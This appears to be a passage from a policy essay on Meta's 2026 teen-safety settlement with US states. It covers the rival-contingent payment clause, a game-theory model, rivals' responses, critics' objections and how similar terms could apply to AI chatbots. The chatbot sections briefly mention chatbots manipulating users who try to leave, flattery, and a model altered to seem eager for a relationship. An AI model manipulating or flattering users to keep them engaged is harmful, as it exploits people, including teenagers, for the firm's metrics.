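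This is close to the access an auditor would need to verify a chatbot firm's promise about its metrics. But the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. The auditor will also check only the changes Meta agreed to, which appear to leave Meta free to train its recommendation systems on how long people watch. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, judged that the deal left the company's core recommendation business largely intact.

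### The clause on rivals

Both the money and the limits on teenagers depend on what Meta's competitors do.

| Term | If rivals don't follow | If rivals follow |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined | One hour on each |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long the daily limit lasts | Five years | Ten years |
| Meta's payments to the states | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

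The condition on limits requires TikTok, YouTube and Snap to all come under what the settlement calls "substantively equivalent obligations." Meta's contingent payment also depends on rivals making comparable payments to the states, but The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) reports that this requirement applies only to the larger platforms. Snap therefore doesn't have to pay. According to VermögensZentrum's *Meta Platforms to pay up to USD18 billion*, half of the contingent payment depends on YouTube and half on TikTok, and each would have to pay the states roughly as much as Meta's whole contingent payment.

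A rival can come under equivalent rules by making a similar settlement or other commitment, by becoming subject to a state or federal law, or by complying voluntarily if someone verifies that it does. A law on time limits wouldn't make TikTok pay the states anything, so teenagers could apparently get the tighter limits without Meta owing the full $5 billion.

Two other provisions protect Meta from competitors that get an easier deal. If a state that settled with Meta gives a rival better terms for comparable claims, it must offer Meta the same terms. The condition that the whole industry has adopted the rules can also lapse if a new app becomes popular with teenagers. To count, the app must work much like the existing platforms, have at least five million teenage users, and hold users for at least 30 minutes a day for four months in a row.

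### Why Meta's promise alone won't move its rivals

In the two-firm game, a simple conditional commitment removes the chance to exploit a restrained rival. Suppose firm A commits to hold back if B does, and to optimize if B does. B can no longer earn 12 by optimizing while A holds back. It earns 10 if both firms hold back and 7 if both optimize, so it holds back. But if both firms would earn 11 by optimizing, B optimizes and the commitment restrains neither firm.

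Meta's deal gives rivals a different choice, because Meta's basic limits apply whatever those rivals do. TikTok can go on optimizing and attract teenagers whom Meta has locked out for the day. If rivals don't follow, Meta can drop its daily limit after five years, or twenty quarters. In the repeated game, even the most patient pair of firms needed retaliation within seventeen quarters. The possible expiry of Meta's limit in 2031 or 2032 should therefore do little to deter TikTok.

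The states have to apply the pressure, and the clause gives them a financial reason to do so. Keller calculates that an average attorney general's office would receive about $235 million from Meta now and $333 million if every condition is met. About $49 million, half of the difference, depends on YouTube. An office undecided about suing YouTube therefore stands to gain that amount if the company settles, on top of anything YouTube itself would pay. Keller calls this a "bounty" on competitors and says she has found no precedent for it.

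Restraining Meta first also makes the states' job easier. In the harsher version of the game, an expected fine between 2 and 6 could keep both firms restrained but couldn't get them to start. Once a court has restrained one firm, a fine in that range is enough to make the other follow. This gives prosecutors a good reason to begin with a large firm even if they can't sue all of them at once.

### A level field or a weapon

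Meta says it wants rivals included because the limits won't work otherwise. Its *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." If Meta believes this, getting competitors to accept the same limits may be worth $5 billion and a longer night block.

The two-firm game supports part of that reading. A firm that a court has already restrained earns 5 while its rival optimizes and 10 once the rival holds back too, so it gains 5 from the change. But it gains the same amount in both versions of the game, including the one in which both firms do best when neither holds back. The clause suggests that Meta wants its rivals restrained now that it has to restrain itself, but it isn't evidence that Meta would have chosen industry-wide restraint over none.

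The $5 billion may also overstate what Meta expects to pay. If Meta thought there was a one-in-five chance that TikTok and YouTube would both meet the conditions, the promise's expected cost was about $1 billion, while the states could still announce a $17.1 billion settlement. Spread over ten years, the full $5 billion would be $500 million a year, or about 0.25% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

Fortune describes the settlement as a play to box in TikTok and YouTube, and some of its terms fit that description. If TikTok and YouTube each paid about $5 billion, they would together pay roughly two dollars for every extra dollar from Meta. The one-hour limit would also favor Meta over TikTok, because a teenager could still spend two hours a day on Meta's apps, one each on Instagram and Facebook, but only one on TikTok.

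Other terms make less sense as a way to hurt competitors. Meta would have to block its own apps for nine hours a night instead of six, and keep its daily limit for twice as long. A law could also trigger those restrictions even if no rival paid anything. The limits on rivals address Meta's complaint about teenagers switching apps, but the payments don't stop teenagers from switching. The payments are easier to explain as a cost imposed on competitors, or as a way to interest the states.

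Teenagers could benefit from the clause regardless of Meta's motive. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, told Bansal and Hendrix that the clause might give Meta leverage over its competitors but could also lead to something like a national baseline. She agreed with Meta that one company's voluntary action isn't enough, and asked why it had taken a courtroom for Meta to say so.

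### What TikTok, YouTube and Snap have done since

TikTok settled with Alabama on 25 September 2026, three days before trial was due to start. ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026) reports that teenagers in the state will get a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and pauses at the same intervals as on Meta's apps. These terms match Meta's basic limits, not the tighter ones, and apply only in Alabama. TikTok had not publicly answered Meta's call to join it.

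The TikTok deal also has a condition, but it depends on other states' attorneys general rather than on TikTok's competitors. Alabama receives $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough attorneys general settle with TikTok. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*, puts the number needed at 40. Alabama can therefore more than double its money by persuading other states to accept TikTok's terms.

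Keller considers TikTok's promises about its product weaker than Meta's. Alabama gains if 40 other states quickly sign a TikTok agreement like its own, but those states may lose Meta's contingent money if TikTok's obligations aren't equivalent to Meta's. Meta could also try to claim TikTok's softer terms in Alabama under its guarantee of equal treatment, though it doesn't appear to have done so.

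YouTube and Snap do not appear to have reached comparable settlements with the states. In an open letter, Meta called on YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same restrictions. YouTube did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked about the letter.

All three companies had settled with private plaintiffs before Meta's deal. TikTok and Snap settled with the plaintiff in the Los Angeles case before her trial. By May 2026, Snap, TikTok, YouTube and Meta had all settled a Kentucky school district's claims (Xu, 2026, *Meta settles school district claims ahead of US social media trial*). TikTok also agreed in August to pay the Justice Department $400 million over children's privacy. None of these cases appears to have produced a daily limit on teenagers' use, so they are weak evidence of whether rivals will accept one.

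### Objections to the settlement

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center on technology policy, criticizes the deal for leaving attention-maximizing feeds on by default. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalized, but few usually use optional tools. The institute cites internal Meta data showing that some safety tools had adoption rates below 2% among young users, and that parents supervised fewer than 1% of young American users' accounts. Jennifer King of Stanford points out that the deal also doesn't restrict endless scrolling.

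Defenders can reply that the most restrictive terms (the time limit, the night block and the pauses) apply by default. Meta also says teenagers can't turn the time limits off. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media gave these protections as a reason to support an imperfect deal. But the reply doesn't address the feed itself, which can be as hard to put down in the first two hours as it was before.

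The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to the age checks and the restrictions on teenagers. Meta has to collect information about everyone to find out who is a teenager. Lawfare argues that this threatens anonymous speech, which the First Amendment protects, even though the agreement tries to limit the data Meta collects. It quotes the foundation's warning that people can't be sure what a website does with the information they give it.

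The institute's preferred remedy might avoid this problem, because a company could change the default feed for everyone without asking anyone's age. Meta would probably resist this remedy much harder, since adults would see the less engaging feed too.

Keller has a different constitutional concern. She thinks the First Amendment would bar legislators from imposing many of these restrictions, and that settlements let officials get around it without giving affected users, including children, a real chance to object. Meta chose to sign and a judge approved the order, but the teenagers who lose access at midnight weren't parties to the case. Her objection is stronger if states use the clause to extend the same terms to apps whose makers never faced trial.

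Other critics say that Meta can easily afford the settlement. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. If Meta paid the full $17.1 billion in equal installments over ten years, it would spend about 0.85% of that revenue each year. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the deal weaker than his own state's.

James Steyer of Common Sense Media sees the settlement as proof that "the prospect of paying real money works." The states had sought about $200 billion, so Meta may have been reacting to that risk more than to the sum it agreed to pay. The payments settle past claims, and whether Meta keeps the limits in the future depends on the court order and the auditor. The settlement could therefore change Meta's conduct even if the money barely affects its profits.

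### What would carry over to chatbots

Meta's settlement probably covers its AI characters only in part, if at all. The published summaries do not appear to mention them. The two-hour daily limit applies to Facebook and Instagram, so a teenager's conversations with a character inside Instagram may count toward it. But people can also talk to the characters on WhatsApp, which the limit doesn't cover. Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026, and the settlement doesn't seem to stop the company from restoring it.

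The clause on rivals also has a gap for chatbots. A teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram can switch to ChatGPT or a companion app, neither of which is on Meta's list of competitors. Even a very popular companion app might not count as a new competitor, because it doesn't work like a social network.

The design could still suit the largest assistants. A few firms serve most of their users, and those firms have the money and reputation to make a lawsuit effective. Eight states are already suing OpenAI, which says it wants rules for the whole industry. A settlement could therefore impose a basic limit on OpenAI at once and a stricter one when Google, Anthropic and Meta accept the same terms. This might also carry less antitrust risk than a private agreement, because each firm would deal with the states, not its competitors.

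The terms would need to change for chatbots. A two-hour limit could cut off a student in the middle of her homework, and it wouldn't restrict how the firm trains the chatbot she uses during those two hours. A chatbot settlement could forbid chatbots from manipulating users who say goodbye, and bar the firm from choosing between versions by how often users return. Rivals would have to accept the same auditor, since none of them could see whether the others were complying with the second rule. King told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's settlement puts AI developers on notice that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to treat children and teenagers.

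#### Small companion apps

A clause like Meta's would miss many companion apps because they are too small. Suppose five apps each have four million teenage users. None reaches the five-million threshold, although together they could have up to 20 million. A chatbot settlement could avoid this by counting the combined share of teenagers' use that goes to apps the rules don't cover.

Small firms are also harder to deter, because a company can't pay more than it has. In the two-firm game, a fine had to exceed 8 to deter a firm with a one-in-four chance of being caught. If the firm's assets are worth only 4, its expected loss is 1, less than the 2 it gains by optimizing. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that even a well-known companion firm can run short of money. An order to change the product, or removal from the app stores, would deter such a firm better than a large fine.

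Meta's clause is a useful precedent because it counts Snap for the limits but doesn't require it to match the payments. A chatbot settlement could likewise ask small firms to follow the rules and pay only for a basic audit. But if the large firms' limits depended on every small app joining, any one app could keep the stricter terms from taking effect. If the terms instead took effect once firms serving, say, 90% of users had joined, no single small app could block them, but the few holdouts would be free to attract users from everyone else.

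#### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained network, so anyone can download, alter and run it. The developer can't add a time limit to copies that people already have, or stop anyone from making those copies more engaging. For their British trial, Kirk and colleagues altered an open model to make it act more eager for a relationship.

But most people use open models through an app or website that someone else runs. The operator chooses the persona, stores the memories, sends the notifications and decides which version to release. A court can impose limits on the operator just as it can on a firm that trained its own model. The rules should therefore apply to whoever offers the chatbot to the public.

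This would leave out people who run a model on their own computers. They are probably a small group, and no company tests versions on them to see which makes them return. Their model can keep habits from its training, including flattery, but they can replace it or change its instructions.

#### Foreign providers

American states can sue a foreign company that does business with their residents, but they may struggle to collect a fine or examine its records if it has no staff or assets in the country. TikTok grew under Chinese ownership, but it had a large American business to protect. A companion app run from abroad by a dozen people may have users in Alabama but no staff or assets there.

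Apple and Google could remove such an app from their stores, and payment companies could refuse to process its subscriptions. Neither step needs the developer's cooperation. Both work best against apps that charge money, and a free website that sells advertising could keep operating. Other countries could bring their own cases, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner did when she questioned four companion firms, but their rules might not match American ones.

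A few foreign apps needn't ruin an agreement among the largest firms. If they take 3% of users, the firms in the agreement lose little by complying. But the limits could drive people to those apps. A ban on romantic personas is more likely to do this than a ban on pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye, because users who want a romantic companion will look for another one, while few people will look for a chatbot that makes them feel guilty.

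#### Adults

Meta's settlement resolved claims about children, and its limits on use apply only to teenagers. The states had strong evidence and wide public support for those claims. A two-hour limit for adults would be much harder to win.

A chatbot settlement could cover adults more easily if it restricted the chatbot's conduct, because states can already use their consumer-protection laws on behalf of customers of any age. A rule against manipulating users who say goodbye also reduces revenue less than a time limit does, so rivals would have less reason to stay out of the settlement.
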